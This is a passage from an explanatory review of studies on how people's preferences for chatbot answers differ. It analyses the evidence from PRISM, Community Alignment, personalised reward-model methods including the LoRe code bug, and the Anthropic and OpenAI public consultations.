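- Traditional versus secular-rational values (18 prompts): religion, family, authority and national pride at one pole, and reason, individual autonomy and openness to social change at the other.
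- Survival versus self-expression values (24 prompts): economic and physical security at one pole, and personal freedom, tolerance and a say in public decisions at the other.

The remaining 18 prompts concerned individualism or gender roles, and Zhang and colleagues left them out of the main results. They focused on the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions because these had best distinguished people's preferences in a pilot study with about 200 people per country.

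One prompt asked how to create a budget and track expenses. In outline, the answers were:

| Type of answer | Advice | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Put essentials first, cut other spending and save at least 10% of income for emergencies | 0 |
| Balanced | Cover the essentials, then set money aside for things like art supplies or music lessons | 0.5 |
| Self-expression | Work out what brings you joy and use the budget to design a life around it | 1 |
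| Default | Sort income and expenses into categories, and consider splitting income 50/30/20 between necessities, extras, and savings or debt | Not scored |

A person's score on a dimension is the average over their scored choices. Traditional answers score 0 and secular-rational ones 1.

### People and models compared

In all five countries, the scores formed a single hump centered near "balanced", though many people fell clearly into each of the four quadrants, including the one that combines traditional with self-expression values. Preferences for chatbot answers were similar across countries, which is surprising because Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions explain large differences between countries on the World Values Survey. Zhang and colleagues suggest that everyday, nonpolitical prompts don't bring out these differences.

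The researchers also collected free-form answers to the prompts from 21 language models. They used another model, GPT-4o, to classify which side of the balanced answer each reply fell on. In English, nearly all the models' scores were in the secular-rational and self-expression quadrant. The scores were somewhat more spread out in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some shifted toward traditional and survival values.

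Zhang and colleagues report that the models' English answers match only 41% of people's scores. This figure is the share of people who scored at or above the lowest model score on both dimensions, so it doesn't measure how many people like the models' answers. In all five countries, participants chose the default Llama answer more often than the 25% expected from random picks: 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India.

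Zhang and colleagues exclude all these choices from their main analysis. They explain that the default answer usually leans secular-rational or self-expression, so counting it would give those sides an extra option. Excluding these choices is sensible for measuring values, but it discards the best evidence that many people are happy with ordinary model answers.

People may also have picked the default for reasons unrelated to values. For a prompt about how to change a flat tire, only the default answer included loosening the lug nuts and jacking up the car. The survival answer contained a promise of a step-by-step guide but no guide, and the self-expression answer included the idea that changing a tire can be meditative.

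### How much of the spread is chance

Someone who sees 20 of the 60 prompts gets about eight prompts on survival versus self-expression and six on traditional versus secular-rational. If people had no stable preferences and picked at random from the three scored answers, a single choice would have a standard deviation of √(1/6), or about 0.41. The standard deviation of an average of n choices would be 0.41/√n, which is about 0.15 for seven choices.

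Dropping the default choices leaves far fewer than seven. If the default was equally popular on every prompt, chance alone would produce roughly this much spread:

| Country | Scored choices per person (survival, traditional) | Standard deviation from chance |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.1, 2.3 | 0.23, 0.27 |
| Italy | 3.8, 2.8 | 0.21, 0.24 |
| France | 3.9, 2.9 | 0.21, 0.24 |
| Brazil | 4.4, 3.3 | 0.19, 0.22 |
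| India | 5.2, 3.9 | 0.18, 0.21 |

These numbers are large for a scale that runs from 0 to 1. If an American with three scored choices on one dimension and two on the other picked at random, they would land strictly inside any given quadrant about 12% of the time, so nearly half of such people would land in one quadrant or another. Random picking would also produce a hump in the middle. With three choices, 26% of people would score exactly 0.5 and only 4% would score 0.

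The 41% figure has the same problem. If the lowest model scores were exactly at the balanced midpoint, between 35% and 42% of people choosing at random would "match" the models, depending on how many of their choices counted.

(The exact amount of chance variation depends on how popular the balanced answer is. If people picked it half the time, the standard deviations in the table would be about 13% smaller.)

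Chance also makes people's scores vary more than models' scores, because each person's score rests on fewer choices. A model's score averages its answers to all 24 or 18 prompts on a dimension, so even if models picked sides at random, their scores would have a standard deviation of only about 0.1. But averaging can't explain why nearly all the models lean the same way, since random answers would leave their scores near the middle.

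Zhang and colleagues do not report a test that separates chance from stable differences. A simple test would be to split each person's prompts into two halves and check whether the scores from one half predict the scores from the other. If they do, some of the spread comes from stable differences between people; otherwise, we can learn little about the people from it.

### Dimensions chosen in advance

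Even if the scores turned out to be stable, we couldn't use them to determine how many dimensions organize people's preferences, because the researchers chose the dimensions before the answers were written. For each prompt, Llama generated candidate answers along four value dimensions, and the researchers chose a set of answers that were clearly distinct and seemed equally plausible. If they had varied humor and length instead, they would have ended up with scores for humor and length.

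The data could show whether there is constraint, meaning that someone who prefers the survival answer on budgeting also tends to prefer it on travel or home decoration. Zhang and colleagues don't report this either, although around 1,600 people saw both prompts in any given pair that all five countries used, which would be enough to begin testing for it.

A positive result would still be hard to interpret, because the answers differ in more than values. Many of the self-expression answers are questions back to the user. In one prompt, a user asked how early to wake up to fit in exercise, a shower, breakfast and a podcast before work. The survival answer added up the times and recommended at least two hours, while the self-expression answer was a question about what kind of morning routine the user wanted to create. Someone who consistently picks the survival answer may just want a direct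 answer.

Some of the labels are also debatable. For the prompt "Are you an AI or a person?", the answer questioning whether the distinction is clear-cut is labeled "traditional". Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have judged the answers by something other than the intended values.

### One favorite per prompt

The survey cannot show whether preferences are single-peaked, because participants named only their favorite answer, and any favorite is compatible with a single-peaked ranking. For most prompts, the answers fall along an axis from survival to self-expression, with a balanced answer in between. Someone who chose the survival answer on budgeting might have ranked the balanced one second, which would be single-peaked, or last, which would not. They might rank it last if they think that people who are short of money need a plan, that people who aren't should enjoy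 it, and that advice that tries to do both helps nobody.

The researchers could have tested this for the three scored answers just by asking people which one they liked least and counting how many named the balanced answer.

Including the default answer would be harder, because it often has no clear place on the axis. Of the default answers to the 24 survival and self-expression prompts, the published labels put eight at balanced, four at self-expression and two at survival. The other ten have a label from a different dimension or no label at all. (This also fits poorly with the researchers' description of the default answers as overwhelmingly self-expression.)

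### When all the answers are alike

The finding about models matters for any study of disagreement over AI behavior, because people can only choose among the answers they see. Developers usually collect preferences by independently generating several answers to a prompt, with some randomness in word choice, and asking an annotator to pick one. When Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate four answers this way to the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", all four began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. An annotator who thinks a chatbot should nudge people back to work could not express that by choosing among these answers.

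The same could happen with the ibuprofen question. If all four answers give the dose with warnings, Ana, who wants a plain answer, and Chloe, who wants a referral to a doctor, both have to choose a version of Warn. The data would then show them agreeing, or differing only over wording. Congressional leaders can hide a division by keeping a bill off the floor, and similar candidate answers can have the same effect even if nobody intends it.

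Across the models, a set of four independent answers contained at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time and at least one survival answer 30% of the time. Adding randomness did not reliably make these answers more common, since it changes the wording more than the values expressed.

Asking one model to write all four answers together and make them represent diverse values did help. The instruction didn't name any values, but the figures rose to 60% for traditional answers and 53% for survival answers. Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. One of GPT-4o's new replies to the procrastinator suggested trying the task for five minutes.

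To find out whether this makes preferences easier to learn, they used prompts from PRISM, a dataset for which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues had recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries. GPT-4o played the part of an annotator with a perfectly consistent goal, such as always picking the most traditional answer. The researchers trained Llama models on these choices and then had GPT-4o compare the trained models' answers with the originals. A win rate of 50% means that training achieved nothing. These are the results for the larger Llama model with direct preference optimization, a method that makes chosen answers more likely and rejected ones less likely:

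| Value to learn | Independent answers, one model | Independent answers, 21 models | Deliberately varied answers, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |

Drawing on 21 models was hardly better than using one, because their answers were so similar. Deliberately varying the answers helped much more, although the gains were smaller with some other methods. GPT-4o made all the choices, so the experiment shows that varied answers can reveal someone's preference, but it doesn't show how many people share it.

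Offering varied answers can also make disagreement look larger than it is in ordinary use. Participants in the five-country survey chose among answers that researchers had picked for their contrast. People who would choose differently among those answers might all be content with the chatbot's default answer.

### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues then used deliberately varied answers to collect a much larger preference dataset, Community Alignment. In two rounds in 2025, 3,603 paid annotators from the same five countries made 233,319 choices, about two-thirds of them in languages other than English. Each annotator held conversations of two to four turns and picked one of four answers at each turn. In the first turn, three answers were varied and the fourth was Llama's default; in later turns, all four were varied. Annotators explained their reasons for 44% of the choices.

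Annotators started with prompts the researchers supplied and then wrote their own, preferably about something important to them. At least ten people responded to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare people's choices on the same prompt. In PRISM, by contrast, each prompt had only one annotator.

The annotators were not a representative sample. About 77% of the Americans had at least a college degree, and 69% of the Indians were men. The researchers removed more than 350 people who failed quality checks and identified a subset of 2,215 who more closely matched their countries' populations in age, gender and ethnicity.

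The instructions for generating the supplied prompts also excluded many of the subjects people might disagree about most, including politics, misinformation, and physical and mental health, so the ibuprofen question would not have qualified. Although annotators received instructions about ranking answers, the dataset records only their favorite, so it can't test single-peakedness any better than the survey can.

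The survey is much better suited to finding stable differences between people. The median annotator made 67 choices, enough to reduce the standard deviation from chance to about 0.05 on the survey's scale. Researchers have since fitted statistical models of individual annotators to these data.

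## Statistical models of individual annotators

PRISM and Community Alignment record which annotator made each choice, so researchers can test whether a person's choices on some prompts predict their choices on others, a property called constraint. In the most careful test so far, predictions tailored to each annotator were no more accurate than using the same predictions for everyone. This is evidence against broad, stable differences between annotators, although they could still have firm opinions about particular prompts.

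For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked participants to hold six conversations with language models: two about their values, two about something controversial and two about anything they liked. Participants wrote the opening prompts themselves, then rated up to four responses from different models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100 that participants couldn't see. Researchers can turn these ratings into choices by treating the higher-scoring response as the preferred one.

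### From responses to personal weights

Developers use preference data to train a reward model, which scores responses so that a chatbot can learn to produce high-scoring ones. Most reward models follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which each response has one score for everybody. If responses A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the chance that an annotator picks A is

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

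Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. If Ana prefers the response that Chloe rejects, this model can represent their disagreement only as an unlikely choice by one of them.

The simplest way to model differences between annotators is to multiply the difference between two responses' scores by a separate positive number for each person. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that a larger number means the person's choices follow the shared ranking more closely. All annotators still favor the same response and differ only in how reliably they pick it.

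Low-rank models allow real differences in taste. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes the idea behind them, which is that a small number of dimensions can capture the variety of annotators' preferences. The best-known version comes from Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, and works as follows:

1. An existing language model turns each prompt and response into a vector, here a list of 4,096 numbers reflecting its content and style.
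2. The method learns a few shared directions. Each direction is another list of 4,096 numbers, and combining it with a response's vector gives the response a score on that direction.
3. Each annotator gets one weight for each direction. A response's personal score is the sum of its scores on the directions, multiplied by that annotator's weights.
4. The personal scores go into the Bradley-Terry formula. A computer adjusts the directions and the weights together until the recorded choices are as probable as possible.
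5. For a new annotator, the directions stay fixed and the computer estimates only the weights, which takes far fewer choices.

Suppose there are two directions, detail and caution. Answer scores 2 on detail and 0 on caution, and Refer scores 0 and 2. If Ana's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, her personal scores are 1.6 for Answer and 0.4 for Refer, so she picks Answer 77% of the time. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, Chloe picks it 31% of the time. (Real directions come without names, and researchers have to work out what they mean.)

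A personal score of this kind has no peak, because someone with a positive weight on detail always prefers more of it. If Answer, Warn and Refer lay along a straight line in the vector space, in that order, the model would have to rank Warn second for everybody, so it couldn't represent Ben, who ranks it first. A method called PAL avoids this by giving each person an ideal point and scoring responses by their distance from it. So when researchers choose a model, they are partly assuming whether people have a favorite amount of something.

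### Types of people

Mixture models assume that preferences come in a few types. *MiCRo* (2025), for example, uses K hidden subpopulations, each with its own Bradley-Terry model. The probability of a choice is an average of these models' predictions, with weights that depend on the context. The model assigns a hidden type to each recorded choice rather than to each annotator, so the same annotator can behave like one type on medical prompts and another on jokes.

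Other cluster models assign each person to a group, such as an opinion group in the consultation tool Polis. A low-rank model can place someone anywhere between Ana and Chloe, whereas a model with two clusters must put that person with one or the other. PAL is a compromise in which each person's ideal point is a blend of several prototypes.

A clustering algorithm will usually return as many groups as the researcher asks for, even if people are spread evenly. The groups are informative only if membership predicts choices the algorithm didn't use to form them.

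### How many dimensions the methods use

The main methods use very different numbers of dimensions or types. Bose and colleagues compared LoRe with PAL and with VPL, which summarizes each person's past choices as a latent vector.

| Method | What the number counts | Number | How researchers chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | Shared directions | Between 2 and 50 | Best predictions on a validation set |
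| PAL | Prototype ideal points | Between 2 and 50 | Best predictions on a validation set |
| VPL | Dimensions of each person's code | 512 | Setting from the original version |
| MiCRo | Subpopulations | K | Set before fitting |
| Reward Basis Decomposition | Shared directions | 1, 5, 8, 10 and 20 | Tried all five, after tuning other settings at 8 |

Each of these is the number of directions that predicted best on a validation set, given a particular set of vectors and amount of data. More choices per person could support more directions, so none of these numbers is an estimate of how many dimensions people disagree on.

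*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many dimensions the disagreement has directly from human ratings. The measure is 1 if all the disagreement follows a single pattern, and it rises as the disagreement spreads over more patterns. But it can't exceed the number of raters, and each item had only three.

### The LoRe bug

Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe predicted 71.0% of held-out choices on PRISM, compared with 62.5% for a single shared model. It did just as well for people outside the training data, using about four examples from each. This looked like strong evidence for a low-dimensional structure that a few choices could reveal.

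Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found that LoRe's released code stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a list, with brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore identify the chosen response from its punctuation. Fixing the bug lowered held-out accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model that supplied the vectors. Correspondence between Eldagla and colleagues and Bose and colleagues indicated that the bug had also affected the published results.

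Bose and colleagues also reported a gain on summaries of Reddit posts, where LoRe reached 65.6% and a shared model reached 60.0%. The dataset has only 40 workers, but they labeled an average of around 4,000 pairs each, which makes it good for finding individual differences. The analysis is worth repeating with corrected code.

### Reward Basis Decomposition

To find out whether individual differences help at all, Eldagla and colleagues split each annotator's weights into two parts:

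w_u = w̄ + δ_u

Here w̄ is shared by all annotators, and δ_u is specific to annotator u. Setting every δ_u to zero leaves one model for the whole population, so the resulting change in accuracy measures how much the individual terms contribute. Unlike LoRe, this model allows negative weights, so one annotator can like exactly what another dislikes.

They applied this method to 200 Community Alignment annotators, with a median of 225 pairs each, and to 1,029 PRISM users, who had about a tenth as much data. Each pair consists of a chosen response and a rejected one, so picking one answer out of four produces three pairs, and 225 pairs represent about 75 choices. They held out whole turns of conversation to test the model on new material.

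On Community Alignment, the pretrained reward model predicted 64% of held-out choices and Reward Basis Decomposition predicted 67%. Removing the annotator-specific terms lowered accuracy by only 0.07 percentage points (± 0.19), or about 6 of the 9,010 held-out pairs, so essentially all of the improvement came from a better estimate of what annotators have in common. The corrected version of LoRe mostly memorized its training choices. It predicted 99.5% of them but only 61% of held-out choices, fewer than the pretrained model did.

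Eldagla and colleagues checked whether they had missed an effect. Removing the method's penalty on large individual terms did not reveal one, and neither did restricting the analysis to the 141 annotators with at least 200 pairs. For 60 new annotators, estimating personal weights from five pairs lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points compared with using the shared direction, and estimating from 50 pairs lowered it by 0.5. On both datasets, a direction fitted to one person predicted that person's choices about as well as a direction fitted to someone else did.

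The method does find individual differences when they are large. Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial annotators who each liked some qualities of a response and disliked others. An annotator's own direction was more accurate than another annotator's by 0.40. They also used real PRISM responses but altered the data so that two groups of users had opposite preferences. With only 15 pairs per user, accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.83.

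These checks show that the method would have detected two opposing camps, even with as little data as PRISM has. They are weaker evidence that it would detect subtle differences, because the signal injected into PRISM was large, at half the size of the typical difference between two responses. Among the artificial annotators, a single direction with positive and negative weights was enough to reach 89%, so the method mostly had to find which side each annotator was on.

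### How large a difference the test could miss

A rough calculation shows how much personal tastes would have to matter before they became visible. Suppose three things add up to determine each choice: the annotators' shared taste, a personal taste that applies to every prompt, and everything else. If all three are normally distributed and the model knows a share s of the total variation, its accuracy is 1/2 + arcsin(√s)/π. An accuracy of 67% from shared taste alone implies that s is about 26%. Adding a perfectly measured personal taste would have these effects:

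| Share of variation due to personal taste | Accuracy | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.0% | 0 |
| 1% | 67.4% | 0.4 |
| 5% | 68.8% | 1.8 |
| 14% | 71.8% | 4.8 |

The last row uses the share of variation that ideology explained in the 2014 survey of American policy opinions. If annotators differed that much along one general dimension, a model that measured it well should have gained several points. The actual change was less than one point. A personal taste that explained 1% of the variation could easily have gone undetected, though, and imperfect estimates of people's weights would hide tastes that explained somewhat more.

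Annotators may therefore have no stable differences, or only weak ones. In either case, a broad dimension comparable to ideology seems unlikely, unless it depends on something that the vectors leave out. Eldagla and colleagues used only one model to produce the vectors, and they say that their result concerns what their method can recover, not whether individual preferences exist.

A third explanation is that people's preferences are stable but specific to each prompt. Ben might always want warnings about medicines and never want them in recipes, while Chloe wants the reverse. A model fitted to Ben's answers on recipe prompts wouldn't predict his answers on medical ones. Stable views on particular issues also outweighed ideology in the 2014 survey. A test on new prompts can't distinguish such views from random answers. To tell them apart, researchers would have to show people the same prompt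 and responses again some weeks later, as Converse did with policy questions.

### Annotators who contradict themselves

There is some evidence that annotators' ratings are noisy. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM for cases in which the same person had rated the same response to the same prompt more than once. They examined 44 cases in which the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to "Hi there! How can I help you today?" as a reply to "Hello". Another gave scores of 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

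Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the person had no real preference, as with the greeting. In another 14, they thought the person had made up a preference on the spot, for instance by seeing the neutral answer as balanced one day and evasive the next. They attributed four to confusion or inattention and one to a real but unsettled opinion.

These cases can't show how common inconsistency is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. In a broader set of near-identical prompts, they found differences of at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs (20%). But they also report a median rate of 56% per annotator, and a robustness check in the same paper found differences in 55% of 43,933 pairs. The higher rates are hard to interpret because they come from matching similar prompts, and PRISM users saw up to four different responses to one prompt. If the larger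 set includes those responses, many of the apparent inconsistencies are just people liking one response more than another.

PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were, provides clearer evidence. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts that asked for essentially the same thing in different words. Annotators' ratings of the two versions were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator rated a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another. Because there were only three pairs, the rates could be quite different for other subjects.

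People's scores can also change while their choices stay the same. A PRISM user in a generous mood might rate all four responses 20 points higher than on another day and still put them in the same order. Annotator models learn from the order, so the most useful experiment would show people the same whole sets of responses again and check whether they pick the same one.

### Disagreements that have reasons

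Noise is unlikely to explain all disagreement between annotators. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several people had compared the same responses. Annotators disagreed about which was better in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, not counting cases where everyone saw at most a slight difference. The researchers then read a sample of the disagreements and looked for causes, allowing more than one for each:

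| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

It is reasonable to prefer a 53-word answer about gold and silver necklaces to a 356-word one, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues did not check whether the same person prefers short answers to other questions. Their findings make pure noise a less plausible explanation for the disagreement, but they fit prompt-specific preferences just as well as general ones.

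Demographic groups also differ in their average ratings. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to prompts about gender. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. Differences like these would be surprising if everyone were answering at random.

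Differences between groups still leave most of the disagreement unexplained. People within each group agreed only modestly about toxicity, with scores between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A difference in average ratings also may not affect which responses people choose. If men and women rank responses in the same order of toxicity but men use lower numbers, both groups will pick the same response from any pair.

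DICES, a dataset of safety ratings, has several raters for each conversation and records their demographics. Researchers can therefore look for clusters of raters who give similar ratings without assuming that the clusters follow demographic lines. Such clusters would count as stable differences only if they predicted the same raters' judgments of other conversations.

In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues found that participants' ratings still differed on near-identical prompts, such as "Does God exist?", which seven religious and seven nonreligious participants had asked. But participants' earlier general statements about what matters in a chatbot were only weakly correlated with the reasons they later gave for their choices, so those statements were little help in predicting what they would choose.

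### Reweighting and reversal

Stable differences between people don't always mean that they want opposite things. Two people may value the same quality to different degrees (reweighting), or one may like what the other dislikes (reversal). If Ana's weight on accuracy is 3 and Ben's is 1, both prefer the more accurate of two otherwise identical responses. If Chloe's weight were -1, she would prefer the less accurate one.

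With several scales, annotators who weight them differently can disagree about trade-offs. In the earlier example, Ana and Chloe both gave positive weights to detail and caution, but Ana usually chose Answer and Chloe usually chose Refer. They would still agree that a response with more detail and more caution was better. If one of them reversed a scale, they would no longer agree on this.

The distinction also affects majority votes. If there are two scales, say detail and caution, and everybody puts positive weight on both, people can be ordered by how much they care about detail relative to caution. The preference between any two responses then switches at most once along that order, so the group is single-crossing. With an odd number of people and no ties, the person in the middle is in the majority on every pair, so the majority's choices can't form a cycle. Cycles become possible if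 the weights on both scales can also be negative, or if there are three scales, even when all weights are positive.

Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, tested for reversal in ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters. People judged faces, artworks, photographs and jokes; none of the datasets concerned AI. Higashi estimated each person's weights from their ratings and compared them with the whole group's average weights.

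Reweighting was enough to model individual differences in ratings of facial attractiveness. Among 60 people who had each rated 5,500 faces, none had weights that were, on the whole, opposed to the group's. In a larger set of 2,501 raters, 1.6% did, but allowing for reversal did not improve predictions.

The results were different for artworks, where the main scale ran from abstract to figurative art and 28% of the 553 raters were on the opposite side from the group as a whole. Raters' weights on this scale were spread continuously around a single peak, so the 28% were not a separate faction. The group's average was only 0.62 standard deviations from zero, and a normal distribution with that average would have 27% of people on the other side, almost exactly what Higashi found. A cluster model with two types would have split this continuous distribution through the middle.

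The amount of reversal depended on who was rating. When 129 university students in Japan and China judged some of the same artworks, only 3% had weights that pointed away from their group's overall weights, compared with 10% in the original sample. People who reversed the scale for art were no more likely than others to reverse it for fashion or landscapes. It would therefore be risky to assume that preferences about chatbots resemble those about either faces or art, or that a result from one group of annotators applies to another.

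Eldagla and colleagues' results provide a limited test of whether some annotators want the opposite of what the group wants in chatbot responses. When they allowed only one shared direction, a negative weight would indicate such an annotator. Weights were negative in 13 of 1,000 fits (200 annotators in five runs each). If 10% of annotators had wanted the opposite, identifying them would have raised the model's accuracy by about 4 percentage points, and no such gain appeared. However, a single direction combines everything that annotators tend to like, from accurate answers to good formatting. Two people who agree on most of these qualities could still have opposite preferences about warmth or caution.

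## Two public consultations on model behavior

Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about a thousand members of the public how AI models should behave, and participants in both consultations agreed on a great deal. The software used in Anthropic's consultation also sorted participants into two groups, but it always produces at least two. OpenAI's consultation is more useful for testing single-peakedness, because participants ranked four responses to each prompt from best to worst. Neither of OpenAI's two reports on the data includes this test.

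### How Polis makes a map

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which had already organized public assemblies on AI, invited Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. They used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how the software turns votes into groups:

1. It makes a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It enters 1 for agree, -1 for disagree and 0 for pass, and drops anyone who voted fewer than seven times.
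2. Most people don't vote on every statement, so it fills each gap with the average vote on that statement.
3. A method called principal component analysis finds the two directions along which people's rows vary most, which gives each person a point on a flat map. Someone with few votes has a row made mostly of averages and so lands near the center. To compensate, the software moves people outward, by a factor of 2.8 for someone who voted on 34 of 275 statements.
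4. A clustering method called k-means splits the points into two, three, four and five groups in turn. The software keeps the split with the clearest separation.

The two dimensions are therefore a design choice in the Polis software. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) explains that Polis uses two so that the map fits on a screen, and that principal component analysis was not designed for yes-or-no data. The University of Melbourne's *The Polis visualisation* points out that the axes don't represent any particular statement.

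The number of groups also depends on the software. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) studied 119 Polis conversations and found that about 75% of those with a recorded number of groups had two. Polis updates its groups as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous result. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number changed in 42 of 112 conversations, usually upward. A Taiwanese consultation on AI regulation ended with five groups, the maximum, according to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025). The Computational Democracy Project, the organization behind Polis, acknowledges in *Opinion Groups* that there is no single right way to detect groups.

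### Collective Constitutional AI

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) report the results of the American consultation. They recruited 1,002 adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and irrelevant statements, which left 275.

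Polis put 708 people in one group and 386 in the other. (The total is more than 1,002, apparently because the published map includes people whose data the researchers later removed as invalid, a step that Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* mentions.)

The two groups agreed about most statements. Huang and colleagues measured this with group-aware consensus, which multiplies the estimated chance that a member of one group agrees with a statement by the same chance for the other group. The median was 0.70, the score of a statement that 84% of each group agree with. They also calculated how evenly people split between agreeing and disagreeing, and the median statement had a split equivalent to 87.5% against 12.5% with nobody passing.

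However, high agreement is normal on Polis. Across Gelauff's 119 conversations, 82% of statements with at least ten votes received more agreement than disagreement. The consensus score also depends on how many groups the software sorts participants into. If 84% of each group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.70 with two groups but 0.42 with five.

Huang and colleagues give two examples of statements that divided the groups. One would have the AI put the common good above individual rights and preferences, and the other would have it put individual liberty and responsibility above collective welfare. Both were among the 21 statements that the researchers wrote to start the conversation, and they had labeled both as potentially controversial. Gelauff found a similar pattern elsewhere, with disagreements making up 29% of votes on organizers' opening statements and 17% of votes on participants'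 statements. The clearest division in the AI consultation may therefore be an old political one that the organizers introduced.

People can also agree on principles and still disagree about behavior. Under the resulting constitution, the model should be as helpful as possible and as harmless as possible. Ana, who wants the chatbot to state the ibuprofen dose, and Chloe, who wants it to send the user to a doctor, could each vote for both principles. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

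One of the opening statements, that the AI should not act as if it were giving official medical or legal advice, raised an issue similar to the ibuprofen dispute. The final constitution has no such principle. It kept only statements with a consensus score of about 0.72 or more, so this one presumably scored lower.

### How much the map captured

Huang and colleagues do not report how much of the variation in votes the two dimensions captured, but they published the votes, so anyone could calculate it. Small and colleagues report that in a Taiwanese conversation about Uber, the first dimension captured 22% of the variance and the second 6.2%. The first dimension separated supporters of Uber from opponents. Its strength is unsurprising, because the organizers had invited both Uber drivers and taxi drivers.

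Voters' policy views tend to be harder to summarize than politicians'. *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (2025) examined answers to policy questions on a website that matches voters with candidates. In data from a 2023 election, three dimensions captured more than 50% of the variance in candidates' answers but only around 30% in voters'. Converse found a similar contrast in 1958.

Participants in the AI consultation voted on about an eighth of the statements on average, so roughly seven-eighths of the table that Polis analyzed consisted of averages filled in for missing votes. These averages contain no information about the individual person, and they hide real connections between statements. If each person had voted on a random eighth, a dimension that explains 22% of the variation in complete votes would explain only about 3% of the variation in the filled-in table. If a dimension explained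 little of the variation in the consultation's table, the cause could therefore be missing votes rather than complicated opinions.

A better check would be whether people's positions on the map predict held-out votes better than each statement's average vote does. If they don't, we learn little from the map about what any one person thinks. Either way, participants never ranked the statements, so we can't use the votes to test for single-peakedness.

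### OpenAI's rankings

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, which OpenAI chose because people might reasonably want different responses to them. For each prompt, participants ranked four responses, explained their ranking and rated criteria for a good response. Three of the responses represented different opinions about how to answer, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. This gave participants more distinct options than they often get when a developer samples every response from one model.

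OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same responses by how well they followed the Spec, and people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

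These gaps are between participants and the Spec, so they don't measure how participants divided among themselves. If 80% of people agreed with the Spec on each pair of responses, two people chosen at random would agree with each other on only 68% of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²). OpenAI also warns that GPT-5 Thinking's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it read the Spec, so some of the 80% may come from the model's ability to guess what people like.

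### Criteria that conflict

In January 2026 OpenAI released the criteria as a dataset, which *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes. Participants rated six criteria per prompt on a scale from -10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria, averaging about 17 participants per prompt.

Some of the criteria contradict each other:

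| Prompt | One criterion | A conflicting criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Would a universal basic income help the US economy? | Give arguments for and against | Take a clear, one-sided stance |
| How can a manager legally avoid hiring women as leaders? | Keep a neutral, nonjudgmental tone | State a clear moral objection |
| What are the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal? | Leave out religious commentary unless asked | Include relevant Islamic context |

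On hiring and polygyny, both criteria had positive average ratings, which could mean that people disagreed or that the same people wanted both. On basic income, participants on average wanted arguments for both sides and rated the one-sided stance negatively. When a participant added a criterion, only that person rated it, so its average may reflect one opinion.

Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version, CoVal-core, which keeps up to four popular and compatible criteria for each prompt. On basic income, its criteria call for thorough pros and cons and leave out the one-sided stance. CoVal-core makes sense for scoring a model, but anyone studying disagreement needs the full version.

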